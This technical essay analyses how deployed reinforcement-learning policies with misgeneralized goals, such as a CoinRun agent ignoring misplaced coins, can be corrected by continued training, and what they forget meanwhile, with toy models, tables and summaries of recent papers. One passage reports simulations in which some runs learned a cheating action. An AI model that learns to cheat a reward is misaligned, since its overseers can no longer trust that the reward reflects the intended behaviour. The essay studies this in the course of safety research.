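The two-choice model assumes that the policy can detect where the coin is and only has to act on it. Trinh and Nguyen found signs to the contrary when they trained a second network to decide, at every step, whether the CoinRun agent should act for itself or hand control to an expert. A version that received the game's image called the expert in 11.4% of steps with the coin present and in none with it absent. A version that received only the agent's internal features, taken from the layer just before the output, called the expert in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, apparently because it had learned to do so near ledges.

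If those features had carried clear information about the coin, the second version should have used it, since using it worked so well for the first version. This evidence is indirect and covers only one layer. Earlier layers may still detect the coin, and if they do, a correction would only have to reconnect them.

If no layer detects the coin, the policy must learn both to detect it and to approach it, which is slow because neither helps without the other. Suppose the pull towards the coin is the product of two weights, one for detecting it and one for acting on it, and this product is added to a starting score of $\theta_0$. The gradient for each weight is then proportional to the other weight. If both start at 0.01, a policy at 1% needs about 4,400 updates to reach 50%, four times as many as when it already detects the coin. If both start at exactly zero, the average update never changes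 either. Exact zeros are unlikely in a real network because its starting weights are random, but a feature that the original training never rewarded could well start out weak.

### Measured recoveries

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 report recoveries that range from minutes to never, but none measures how long plain policy-gradient updates take to correct a misgeneralized goal. The closest test is in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025), where agents steer a point to a goal on a plane. Before training, ten gradient steps taught the agents to choose "right" everywhere. They then had to unlearn this habit to reach goals in all directions.

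Ten steps were enough to trap three of the six methods for the whole run. Their actions became almost completely predictable, and they hardly ever tried anything but "right". Two methods nearly matched the performance of unbiased agents, and both tried a burst of varied actions early on before settling down. One of them, Zhang and colleagues' own method, learns by self-supervision and receives no reward. The sixth, an actor-critic method, is the closest to the policy gradients discussed here. It recovered only partly, and its results differed widely between the five random seeds.

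The three failures had another cause besides rare attempts. All six methods reuse an episode that missed its goal by treating the place the agent reached as the goal. An agent that always goes right therefore collects many "successes" at reaching places on the right, and copying these strengthens the habit. The method that Zhang and colleagues propose also scores each episode against the original goal, which provides evidence that going right was a mistake.

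In a second test, the goals lay in one of four connected rooms for 20,000 training episodes, then moved without notice to the diagonally opposite room. The proposed method returned to its earlier level of performance, while the actor-critic method settled clearly below its earlier level.

Robots have learned much faster when people step in during training. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) reports that a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot each learned a task within 15 minutes from live human corrections and demonstrations, with no reward signal and no earlier training. These robots had no wrong goal to unlearn. Their updates also combined reinforcement learning with imitation, so the 15-minute result is weak evidence of how long training on reward alone would take.

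The form of the reward can affect how quickly and reliably a language model improves. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared three rewards for small models that answer questions by searching. One rewarded only answers that exactly matched the right one, and the other two gave partial credit. In the longest run, of 310 steps, the model trained on exact matches improved its exact-match score only late. One of the partial-credit rewards led in the two shorter runs. The other produced the study's highest score in the longest run, 0.352 against 0.092 for the untrained model, but training with it collapsed between steps 130 and 190 in another run. Partial credit can reward a model before it is able to do the whole task, so a larger share of its attempts provide a training signal.

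### Ways to shorten the plateau

The table below uses the two-choice model to roughly compare the usual remedies. It lists the number of updates until the policy picks the intended goal half the time, with a step size of 0.1 and a reward gap of 1 unless otherwise noted in the row.

| Change to the training | From 10% | From 1% | From 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain policy gradient) | 133 | 1,082 | 10,128 |
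| More random choices (temperature 2) | 195 | 578 | 1,539 |
| Entropy bonus with weight 0.5 | 84 | 415 | 2,640 |
| Rewards divided by their standard deviation | 53 | 197 | 632 |
| Step size ten times larger | 13 | 108 | 1,013 |
| Imitating a supervisor who always chooses correctly | 31 | 56 | 79 |

**Exploration** means making the policy try less likely actions. One way is to raise the temperature, which flattens the policy's probabilities. At a temperature of 2, an action with a probability of 1% is tried about 9% of the time. This also raises the error rate from 1% to about 9% on choices the policy already gets right 99% of the time, and in deployment real users bear those errors. The table also shows that a higher temperature slows correction when the policy already picks the intended goal one time in ten, because each change in the weight has less effect on the probabilities.

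A correction depends on exploration reaching the right behaviour, because the reward can only evaluate behaviours that the policy tries (*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*). Training can also turn poor attempts into better examples. *TrajEvolve* (2026) removes redundant steps from a language-model agent's attempts and trains on the improved versions, which gave steeper learning curves early on, when the unaided model seldom succeeded. *PRICE-RL*, an algorithm for designing biological sequences, splits each update into a part that reweights what the policy already produces and a part that pushes it into new regions, and adjusts the balance between them. Such a push could help a correction that has stalled because the policy rarely tries the right behaviour, but it could equally lead a deployed policy into untested behaviour.

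**An entropy bonus** is the bonus for random choices that PPO usually includes. In the two-choice model, a bonus with weight $\tau$ changes the update to

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \alpha\,p(1-p)\,(\Delta-\tau\theta).$$

When $\theta$ is very negative, the bonus adds to the push towards the intended goal. As $\theta$ grows, the bonus starts to push the other way, and $p$ stops rising at $\theta = \Delta/\tau$. With $\tau = 0.5$, the policy never picks the intended goal more than 88% of the time. With $\tau = 0.1$, the limit is above 99.99%, but correcting a policy that starts at 1% still takes about 800 updates. Lowering the bonus after the switch would avoid much of this trade-off between a fast switch and a high limit.

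**Dividing rewards by their standard deviation** is common, for example in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each of a language model's answers against its other answers to the same prompt. When successes are rare, the standard deviation is small, so each success counts for more. The wait for a correction then grows with $1/\sqrt{p}$ instead of $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability of success. The division also enlarges lucky or mistaken rewards.

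**Demonstrations and corrections** show the policy the right action, so it does not have to find it by chance. Under imitation the weight moves by about $\alpha$ per update however small $p$ is, which is why the last row of the table barely grows. But imitation is supervised learning, so the policy also learns the supervisor's faults. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) notes that people's interventions on robots can be inconsistent. Its method pulls the policy less strongly towards the human's action in situations where interventions are very inconsistent, which allows the robot to outperform its teacher. Robot developers increasingly combine imitation with reinforcement learning. *GigaBrain-0.7* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one method that learns from demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert corrections together, and another that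 pairs each failure with its correction.

The timing of the supervisor's help also matters. Trinh and Nguyen's CoinRun agent did better when it asked for help at random moments than when it asked because its choice of action looked uncertain, since those requests usually came too late.

**Larger steps** shorten the plateau in direct proportion, until the wait for the policy to first try the right action sets the limit. PPO's clipping also limits the speed. If every batch raised the probability of the right action by the full 20% that the method typically allows, going from 1% to 50% would take about 22 batches. Larger steps also add noise, which can change the outcome. In Geodesic's simulations with small batches and large steps, some runs sampled the cheating action early and learned it, although the average update from the same starting point led to the honest action. A larger step also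 moves the weights further from those that support the policy's other abilities.

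## What does the policy forget while it is being corrected?

A policy under correction can lose any ability that its live experience no longer exercises. Game and robot agents have lost whole skills early in further training. Language models trained by reinforcement learning have lost between almost nothing and more than ten percentage points on other tasks, and researchers disagree about why.

### How correcting one skill damages another

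Because all situations share the same weights, correcting one skill can interfere with another, and a short formula measures by how much. Let $f(s)$ be the logit in situation $s$, the number that the logistic function turns into the probability of the right action. In the two-choice model this was the single weight $\theta$. In a network with many weights, each unit that a small update adds to the logit in the new situation changes the logit in an old one by

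$$\kappa = \frac{\nabla_\theta f(s_{\text{old}})\cdot\nabla_\theta f(s_{\text{new}})}{\lVert\nabla_\theta f(s_{\text{new}})\rVert^2}.$$

If the two situations depend on separate weights, $\kappa$ is zero and there is no interference. If $\kappa$ is negative, the correction damages the old skill.

Suppose the deployed CoinRun policy dodges enemies correctly 95% of the time, the live levels contain no enemies, and $\kappa$ stays at $-\tfrac12$. The logit for dodging starts at $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$. Raising the probability of heading for the coin from 1% to 50% raises the logit for that action by 4.60. The logit for dodging falls by half as much, 2.30, to 0.65, which is a probability of 66%. When the probability of heading for the coin reaches 90%, the probability of dodging correctly has fallen to 39%.

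| Starting probability of heading for the coin | Dodging when the coin reaches 10% | Dodging at 50% | Dodging at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 86% | 68% |
| 1% | 85% | 66% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 64% | 38% | 17% |

The rarer the right action is at the start, therefore, the more updates the correction takes and the more the policy loses of its old skills. For the policy that starts at 1%, most of this loss comes late. Dodging is still at 85% when the long plateau ends, then falls to 39% during the much shorter switch that follows. An operator who tested dodging only during the plateau would badly underestimate the final loss.

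In this model the loss depends on how far the logit moves, whatever the step size. In the language-model experiments described below, step size mattered a great deal, so this model leaves out something important.

How much the policy forgets also depends on what it encounters during continued training. If enemies were as common as misplaced coins and the same reward were at stake, mistakes in dodging would also produce updates. Dodging would then never fall below about 85%, provided those updates did not disturb the pursuit of coins.

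Interference can also be harmless or even helpful. A policy that fetches coins anywhere also earns full reward in the original levels, so correcting a policy's goal need not reduce its reward there, and the skills at risk are those that the correction does not use.

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, built an example small enough to calculate $\kappa$ exactly. An agent on a line has to walk right to an apple and then left to return home. Its observation is $-c$ on the way out and $c$ on the way back, and it steps right with a probability set by the logit $w\,o + b$, where $o$ is the observation. The weight $w$ lets the agent tell the two phases apart, but the bias $b$ pushes it the same way in both. Each unit of learning to go right on the way out therefore takes

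$$\frac{1-c^2}{1+c^2}$$

units from the logit for going left on the way back. The result is one half at $c \approx 0.58$, nearly one when $c$ is small, and zero at $c = 1$.

The agent first trained only on the way back, then on the whole trip with plain policy-gradient updates. As the formula implies, it forgot more when $c$ was smaller. It also forgot more when the apple was further away, because it seldom finished the first phase and so seldom practised the way back.

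### Losing a skill by no longer reaching it

The apple's distance matters because a policy gradient learns only from situations that the policy's own actions lead to, whereas in supervised learning the developer decides what the training data contain. An agent that starts dying at the first pit gets no practice at anything beyond it. Even a successful correction changes the data. Touching the coin ends a CoinRun episode, so an agent that learns to fetch coins placed early in a level sees less of the level's end.

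Wołczyk and colleagues divide a task into states near the start, which the agent visits often, and far states, which it can reach only by getting through the near ones. They describe two ways in which a trained agent can lose its skill on the far states:

- In a state coverage gap, the agent is good at the far states but has never learned the near ones. While it learns the near states, its skill on the far ones decays.
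- In an imperfect cloning gap, the agent is a slightly flawed copy of a good one. Its small errors add up early in each episode, so it seldom reaches the far states, and the updates that correct the early errors damage its behaviour there.

A deployed policy faces the first gap if its users add an unfamiliar step before a familiar task, and the second if a modest early failure cuts most episodes short.

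In one toy example, interference stops the correction. The agent earns 1 for each step that takes it to a good state or keeps it there, 0 for staying in the starting state and $-1$ for leaving the good state. A single parameter $\theta$ sets both the probability of moving to the good state, $\theta$, and the probability of staying there, $2\,|\theta-0.5|$. Earlier training covered only the good state and left $\theta$ at 0, so the agent never leaves the good state but also never reaches it from the starting state. Raising $\theta$ makes the agent more likely to reach the good state but also, until $\theta$ passes 0.5, more likely to leave it. Gradient ascent raises $\theta$ to 0.11 and stops there, with an expected discounted return of 2.22. The return would be 10 at $\theta = 1$, but $\theta$ would first have to pass through values with returns below 2.22.

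Larger experiments showed both gaps. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push another object around a wall, all in one episode. The policy could already do the last two stages, but it forgot them during further training while it learned the first two, and it ended up no better than a policy trained from scratch. Its success rate on the last stage had fallen to zero after 100,000 steps, even though it still gave high probability to some of the right actions. It later relearned that stage, but the resulting policy was different from the original. These runs used soft actor-critic, an off-policy method, so they are indirect evidence about on-policy updates.

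Researchers used PPO to train an agent on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple room by room. They first trained it from Room 7 onwards, then had it play from the first room. Its success rate in Room 7 dropped considerably while it practised the earlier rooms. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent started reaching Room 7 again, but never returned to its original level.

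An example of the imperfect cloning gap comes from NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels. The starting policy had learned by imitating a rule-based program and scored over 5,000 points, but it rarely left the first level. Further training with a version of PPO made it worse, and it did not recover. Runs that added a penalty for drifting from the original policy scored over 10,000 points, so the method could do better on this task. Tests that started agents directly on deeper levels showed that ordinary further training had damaged their play there.

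One of those levels was a box-pushing puzzle that gives no immediate reward, although solving it unlocks equipment that helps later. The agent lost the ability to solve it partly because other behaviour earned more reward in the short term. A correction can remove a useful skill in the same way if the live reward does not reflect its value.

The experiments measured success only on the downstream task. A deployed policy may also have abilities that its current users never need but future users will, and the experiments did not measure the loss of those abilities.

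Later papers differ on how much such losses matter. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) studied agents that learned from recorded data and then continued training online without it. In the recorded situations, their policies generally moved away from the original ones. The paper interprets this as forgetting experience irrelevant to the online task. That is reasonable for an agent with one job but less so for a general assistant.

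In a similar setting, *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) found that agents lost much of the varied behaviour from their earlier training when developers discarded the recorded data but kept training the policy to imitate its online experience. The agents then explored a narrower range of situations, and the critic became worse at telling good situations from bad. Imitation, a supervised loss, caused this damage, but reward-driven updates can do similar damage. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites Video PreTraining, an agent whose reinforcement learning made initial progress and then collapsed when its developers removed the penalty for drifting from the original policy.

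### Does reinforcement learning forget less than supervised fine-tuning?

On-policy training is generally thought to cause less forgetting in language models than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports this as a notable advantage. If this is right, online correction should change a deployed model with comparatively little forgetting.

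Much of the evidence that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning comes from Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*. They trained an open 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of versions with different settings, some by supervised fine-tuning and some by GRPO with a reward for correct answers only. They then compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between the new task and unrelated tests. With reinforcement learning, scores on the unrelated tests hardly changed as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only by losing old abilities, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

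*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Both teams attribute this to the on-policy data. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing four training methods on the chemistry task. The two that used the model's own answers caused less forgetting than the two that used outside answers, whether or not they also penalized wrong answers.

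Two studies from late 2026 point to the learning rate instead. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated the experiment in which Chen and colleagues had found the most forgetting from supervised fine-tuning. With a different learning rate and batch size, supervised fine-tuning matched GRPO's gain on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere. In a tool-use experiment, two supervised runs differed by only 1.03 percentage points on the new task, but the higher-scoring run kept 9.27 points less of the old abilities.

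Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, tested how the source of the training data affects forgetting. They used distillation, which trains a small student model to match the word-by-word probabilities of a larger teacher. Each student trained for 150 steps on answers written either by itself or by the teacher, with the rest of the training the same in both cases. Average scores on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points at a learning rate of 0.00001, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at 0.00005. The source of the answers made little difference by comparison. In a finer sweep of learning rates, students usually forgot slightly more when trained on their own answers.

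The studies answer different questions:

| Study | What it compares | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, each with many settings | Which whole method gave the better trade-off in those tests | How much of the gap comes from on-policy data, since the reward and the objective differ too |
| Joshi and colleagues | Mostly two ways of learning from examples, over many settings | That supervised fine-tuning can forget very little | Whether reinforcement learning is as sensitive to its settings |
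| Piskorz and colleagues | On-policy and off-policy distillation, with all else equal | That on-policy data alone did not protect old abilities | How training on a reward behaves |

One weakness of distillation as a stand-in for online correction is that the teacher supplies a target for every word of every answer, while a policy gradient may get one noisy number for the whole answer. Piskorz and colleagues therefore weaken a leading explanation of why reinforcement learning forgets less, but they do not show that it forgets as much.

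On-policy training may still need less careful tuning. Joshi and colleagues also tested self-distillation, an on-policy method in which the model learns from a version of itself that has seen the example answer. It kept old abilities over a wider range of learning rates than supervised fine-tuning did. On bar-exam questions, supervised fine-tuning at its best settings gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 elsewhere, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. The wider range matters for live correction, where an operator may have little chance to search for good settings.

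The learning-rate results also show that the two-choice model leaves out unnecessary weight movement. A student trained at the higher rate for the same 150 steps can move its weights much further than the new task requires, and some of that movement is probably noise. The student then loses old skills to this extra movement as well as to the correction itself. Joshi and colleagues tested whether the distance the weights moved or the model's fit to the new task could give early warning of forgetting, but neither measure separated the runs that forgot badly from the rest.

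In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on five tasks in turn with standard reinforcement learning catastrophically forgot earlier tasks. The models handled images and text, and the tasks included medical questions, navigation and financial charts. The researchers chose datasets from 2025, which the models were less likely to have seen in their original training. They suggest that older tests hid the forgetting because the models already knew similar material, which made the skills easier to keep.

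A loss can also occur within one subject. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, trained three copies of Qwen3-8B with GRPO on different mathematics datasets. On harder competition problems, the copies scored on average 11.43 points below the original model. Students that learned on-policy from these copies lost 8.56 points. The averages probably exaggerate the typical loss, because the researchers counted a benchmark as outside the training range if any of the three copies scored at or below 97% of the original model's score.

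Other measurements show less forgetting. *CapTrack* (2026) trained models on about 41,000 legal examples with GRPO and found an average decline of roughly 4% across groups of abilities, similar to the decline from another common method. Llama's ability to follow instructions and keep to a required format declined more.

Forgetting does not require a new task. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) describes models that forget how to solve problems they had mastered while training continues on the same set. *RLoop* (2025) also found models forgetting how to solve old problems while learning to solve new ones. Early in training they gained more than they lost, so the rising average score hid the losses.

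On this evidence, reinforcement learning often preserves old abilities better than a carelessly tuned supervised method, but it does not do so automatically. Most of the conditions under which the favourable results appeared are missing when a policy is corrected online with large update steps on a narrow stream of live data.

### Can KL divergence predict the loss?

If developers could tell from the live data how much the policy was forgetting, they would not need to test every old ability. Shenfeld and colleagues proposed such a measure. It is the KL divergence between the original policy $\pi_0$ and the updated policy $\pi$, averaged over situations $x$ from the new task $\tau$:

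$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The sum is over possible actions or answers $y$. It is zero if the two policies agree and grows as the new policy gives less probability to what the old one did.

The first test used a small network that had learned to classify clothing images and to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. The network could name any digit of the right parity, so many different policies were equally correct. After further training on the digits, the test measured how much the network had forgotten about clothing. KL divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across both training methods. The size of the weight changes accounted for 34% to 58%, depending on how it was measured. In language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

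They also gave a reason why on-policy training should keep the divergence small. Under certain conditions, a policy gradient with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the policy closest to the original among those that always succeed. Here closeness is measured by KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the new policy to the old. If the policy family can represent it, this closest policy is the original restricted to its successful answers. Its KL divergence from the original is then $-\ln p_0$, where $p_0$ is the original policy's probability of success.

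That result is less reassuring when the policy rarely succeeds. The distance is 0.69 for a policy that already succeeds half the time, and 4.6 for one that succeeds 1% of the time. No method can completely remove the second policy's failure with a change smaller than 4.6, so a preference for nearby solutions only avoids movement beyond that minimum.

The two-choice example also shows why KL divergence on the new task cannot be a general measure of forgetting. When the coin probability rises from 1% to 50%, the divergence in the coin situation is 0.64 for any $\kappa$, but dodging falls by 29 points with $\kappa = -\tfrac12$ and does not change with $\kappa = 0$. KL divergence can rank training runs of one network on one pair of tasks by forgetting, because the interference is similar across those runs. It is much less informative about another network or another old skill.

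Later tests fit this reading. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that larger divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, though it had only six points per comparison. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its old abilities than a supervised one, despite diverging further from the original. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads (components that pass information between words) that the original model used for the task, compared with 52% for the supervised model. The study covered only one model and applied reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning, so the two methods started from different points.

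Luo and colleagues argue that the divergence has to be measured on the old task. If an answer has at most $H$ words or word pieces, the reward varies by at most $B$, and $\bar D$ is the average divergence per word on the old task, then

$$|\text{change in old-task return}| \;\le\; B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D}.$$

The dodging example has one decision and a reward of 0 or 1, so $H = 1$ and $B = 1$. When dodging has fallen from 95% to 66%, $\bar D$ is 0.26 and the bound is 36 points, not far above the actual loss of 29. The guarantee is much harder to use for long answers, because guaranteeing a loss below 10 points on answers of 1,000 words requires an average divergence of at most 0.00002 per word.

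*Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) gives a related result for supervised prediction. If a model has fully learned the old task, its cross-entropy loss on that task rises by exactly the KL divergence between its old and new predictions there.

Some versions of GRPO include a KL penalty, but they apply it to the current task. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, this penalty did not reduce forgetting and slowed learning of the new tasks. For a deployed policy, rising divergence on live data is a useful warning that the policy is changing, but only tests on old situations show which abilities it has lost.

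### When an old behaviour vanishes

Forgetting can mean that an old behaviour gets worse or that the policy stops producing it at all. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) separates the two using a model introduced by Chen and colleagues. In this model, the policy produces the old behaviour with probability $\beta$ and the new one with probability $1-\beta$. The ideal policy would keep a share $\alpha$ of the old behaviour.

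Suppose first that training uses only examples of the new behaviour, as in supervised fine-tuning on fresh demonstrations. If the two behaviours never overlap, the quantity that training minimizes is

$$\ln\frac{1}{1-\beta} + \text{(error in the new behaviour)}.$$

The first term grows with $\beta$, so the best value is $\beta = 0$. The old behaviour disappears even if the policy could reproduce it perfectly, because any probability given to it leaves less for the examples. Imitating a supervisor has this drawback, although it was by far the fastest remedy in the earlier comparison for policies that rarely take the right action.

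Now suppose that training samples from the policy itself and pulls it towards the ideal mixture. The corresponding term is

$$\beta\ln\frac{\beta}{\alpha} + (1-\beta)\ln\frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha},$$

which is smallest at $\beta = \alpha$, so the old behaviour keeps its share. The updates also barely change the old behaviour itself if it is very different from the new one. This is the mathematical case for on-policy training, but it assumes that the target still contains the old behaviour.

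Rewarding only the new behaviour does not guarantee that the policy keeps the old one. Suppose a policy produces each behaviour half the time, the new one earns 1 more reward, and training adds a penalty of weight $\lambda$ for moving away from the original policy. The best policy then keeps the old behaviour with probability $1/(1+e^{1/\lambda})$, which is 27% at $\lambda = 1$, 1.8% at $\lambda = 0.25$ and about 0.005% at $\lambda = 0.1$. Without a penalty, the probability goes to zero. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan find the same collapse in a recent reward-seeking method when its penalty is too weak.

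Sampling can make the policy lose an old behaviour even when the target is right. If that behaviour has fallen to 1% of answers, 37% of batches of 100 answers contain no example of it, and updates from those batches resemble training on the new behaviour alone.

The conclusion also depends on the policy having separate components for the two behaviours. When Chen and colleagues simulated a policy with a single peak, which could only slide from one behaviour to the other, on-policy training caused slightly more forgetting than the supervised objective. For the same gain on the new behaviour, overlap with the old one fell by 0.70 with on-policy training and by 0.64 with the supervised objective. With two peaks, the supervised objective reduced the overlap by 0.12, while on-policy training left the old peak largely intact.

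The aim of a correction is often to remove the old behaviour in the situation where it fails. Losing that behaviour becomes a problem if it is still right in other situations and the network does not distinguish them well from the failing one. For example, a coding assistant that learns to stop asking one group of users for confirmation may stop asking everyone.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) models a more hopeful case, in which the old and new tasks follow the same underlying rule and several answers are equally correct, such as "4" and "four". Supervised fine-tuning also learns the teacher's preference among the correct answers, which can shift the boundary between right and wrong on the old task. Reinforcement learning with exact gradients rewards all correct answers equally and keeps perfect accuracy on both tasks, provided it starts with perfect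 accuracy on the old task and no such preference. Fetching the coin follows one rule in the old and new CoinRun levels, so correcting that goal resembles this case. Dodging enemies is a separate skill, and the result does not guarantee that the policy keeps it.

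## How can the old abilities be protected during a correction?

The most dependable way to protect old abilities is to keep old situations in the training, either by having the policy practise them or by penalizing changes in its behaviour there. Penalizing every departure from the original policy is simpler, but it also preserves the failure being corrected. A correction therefore works best when the protection covers only the situations where the old behaviour was right, so developers must be able to recognize those situations.

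### Smaller steps and protected weights

Lowering the learning rate requires no extra setup. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) used supervised learning to train small models on English text and then on Spanish. Lower learning rates caused less forgetting, but the number of steps needed to reach the same Spanish score rose in inverse proportion, and below a certain rate there was no further benefit. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) recommends the smallest rate that does not hurt performance on the new task.

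In the two-choice model, making the step size ten times smaller lengthens a correction from 1,082 updates to 10,820, so a policy that keeps failing while it learns would fail for longer. The smaller step only avoids weight movement that the correction didn't need, and the loss from interference stays the same.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) instead penalizes changes to the weights that the old abilities depend on. It adds this term to the quantity that training minimizes:

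$$\lambda\sum_j F_j\,(\theta_j-\theta_j^{0})^2$$

Here $\theta_j^0$ is the original value of weight $j$, and $F_j$ estimates how strongly the policy's outputs on old data respond to that weight. The method needs old data once, to compute $F_j$, and then stores two extra numbers per weight. Its weakness is that the correction may have to change weights that the old skills use.

In *RECALL*, Karli and Fitzgerald (2026) compared these methods on a robot model that succeeded in 59.8% of attempts at ten simulated tasks. For five weak tasks, they collected expert demonstrations that each began at a moment when the robot seemed unsure, then trained the model to imitate them. The small step they tested was one-thousandth of the usual peak.

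| Training | All ten tasks | Five tasks to be corrected | Five other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New demonstrations only, usual step size | 28.4% | 0.4% | 56.4% |
| New demonstrations only, very small step | 62.8% | 34.4% | 91.2% |
| The same small step with EWC | 61.4% | 32.0% | 90.8% |
| New demonstrations mixed with all the old ones | 72.4% | 49.2% | 95.6% |

Without protection, the model failed almost completely even on the tasks that the demonstrations were meant to fix, probably because the demonstrations covered only the later parts of each task. Small steps preserved the old tasks but taught the model little, and adding EWC to them didn't help. Replay did best both at preserving the old tasks and at learning the ones being corrected.

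### Replaying earlier experience

Replay mixes stored earlier experience into the new training data. If developers still have a simulator of the old situations, the current policy can practise in it alongside its live work, and the ordinary policy-gradient update applies. In the earlier CoinRun example, the policy's dodging rate stayed above about 85% when it met enemies as often as misplaced coins.

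Recorded episodes are harder to reuse because an older version of the policy produced them, while the formula averages over the current policy's behaviour. A learner can compensate by multiplying each action's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the older one. This becomes less reliable as the two policies diverge.

In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) measured how long such recordings stay useful. Their system serves a language model to users, stores its conversations with a score for each, and trains a small adapter on random samples from this store while the model goes on working. They tested it on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, which had to obey complex rules while another model kept devising new ways to make it break them. With a simple policy-gradient method, results improved as the maximum age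 of a recording rose from 1 update to 25, but training collapsed at 50.

The experiment ran through 100 scenarios in five groups of 20. Forgetting was the drop from a model's best score on an earlier group to its final score on that group. The untrained model passed 27.2% of scenarios. PPO raised this to 49.0%, with 5.4 points of forgetting, while a method that also learns from written feedback reached 75.2%, with 4.2 points. Putting past examples in the prompt left the model at 24.1%, with 8.9 points of forgetting. All five groups came from the same task, so these figures don't measure forgetting of unrelated abilities. The store held only recent conversations, so it couldn't have protected those abilities.

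What the store contains matters at least as much for off-policy methods, which can learn from old episodes without the ratio. Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems*, tried four kinds of store on a computer system whose workload kept changing:

- A small store lost the earlier workloads.
- A very large one contained too few examples of a new workload to learn it well.
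- Sampling equally from a large and a small store solved that problem, but the policy then forgot a workload that stayed away for a long time.
- A separate store for each workload preserved the rare one but did worse than the large-and-small mixture when a workload was new.

*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that replay made off-policy learning more robust to forgetting than on-policy learning in simulated physical systems, but replay only delayed and slowed the forgetting.

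Developers may also have lost the old data, or may have no right to keep it, but a language model can generate a substitute. Marek and colleagues prompted a small Llama model with only the marker that opens a text, and it produced passages resembling its original training data. They then taught it a language for describing computer chips, with a penalty on any change to its word-by-word predictions for those passages. Its scores on general-knowledge tests hardly fell. The penalty also worked when applied to text from another model's training data, but training the model to predict that text in the ordinary way caused more forgetting than no protection at all.

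In the English and Spanish test, replay removed the need for small steps, so the model could learn quickly without forgetting much. Replay could not help a model with no spare capacity. A model with 6 million parameters, trained on 17,000 word pieces per parameter, could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English.

Old data can also slow a policy's learning. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, pretrained agents that kept training on their old recordings improved more slowly than agents that started from scratch with the same recordings. Removing the recordings was worse for the usual methods, and on one simulated kitchen task, two of the three methods immediately fell to almost no successes and never recovered. Their critics had learned to give low scores to actions missing from the recordings. Once online, the critics used these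 scores to judge new experience, and the low scores spread faster than the new data could correct them.

The paper's remedy, warm-start RL, runs the frozen original policy for 5,000 steps before any update and adds that experience to the store. The experience comes from the original policy under live conditions, so it links the old data to the new and helps the critic adjust once updates begin. In the original tests, warm-start RL prevented the lasting loss and learned faster than methods that kept the old data. Later work, described below, found it less dependable. These agents all learned off-policy, but PPO, an on-policy method, also starts a deployment with a critic whose predictions are out of date.

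### An anchor also holds on to the failure

A more direct protection is a penalty, often called an anchor, on the KL divergence between the updated policy $\pi$ and the original $\pi_0$. Training then maximizes the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the anchor. For a single situation in which action $a$ is worth $Q(a)$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(a) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\beta}.$$

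In the two-choice model, the logit for the intended goal therefore stops at $\theta_0+\Delta/\beta$, however long the updates continue. With a reward gap $\Delta$ of 1, these are the highest probabilities that the correction can reach:

| Strength of the anchor | Start at 10% | Start at 1% | Start at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 23% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 45% | 7% | 0.7% |
| $\beta = 0.2$ | 94% | 60% | 13% |
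| $\beta = 0.1$ | 99.96% | 99.6% | 96% |

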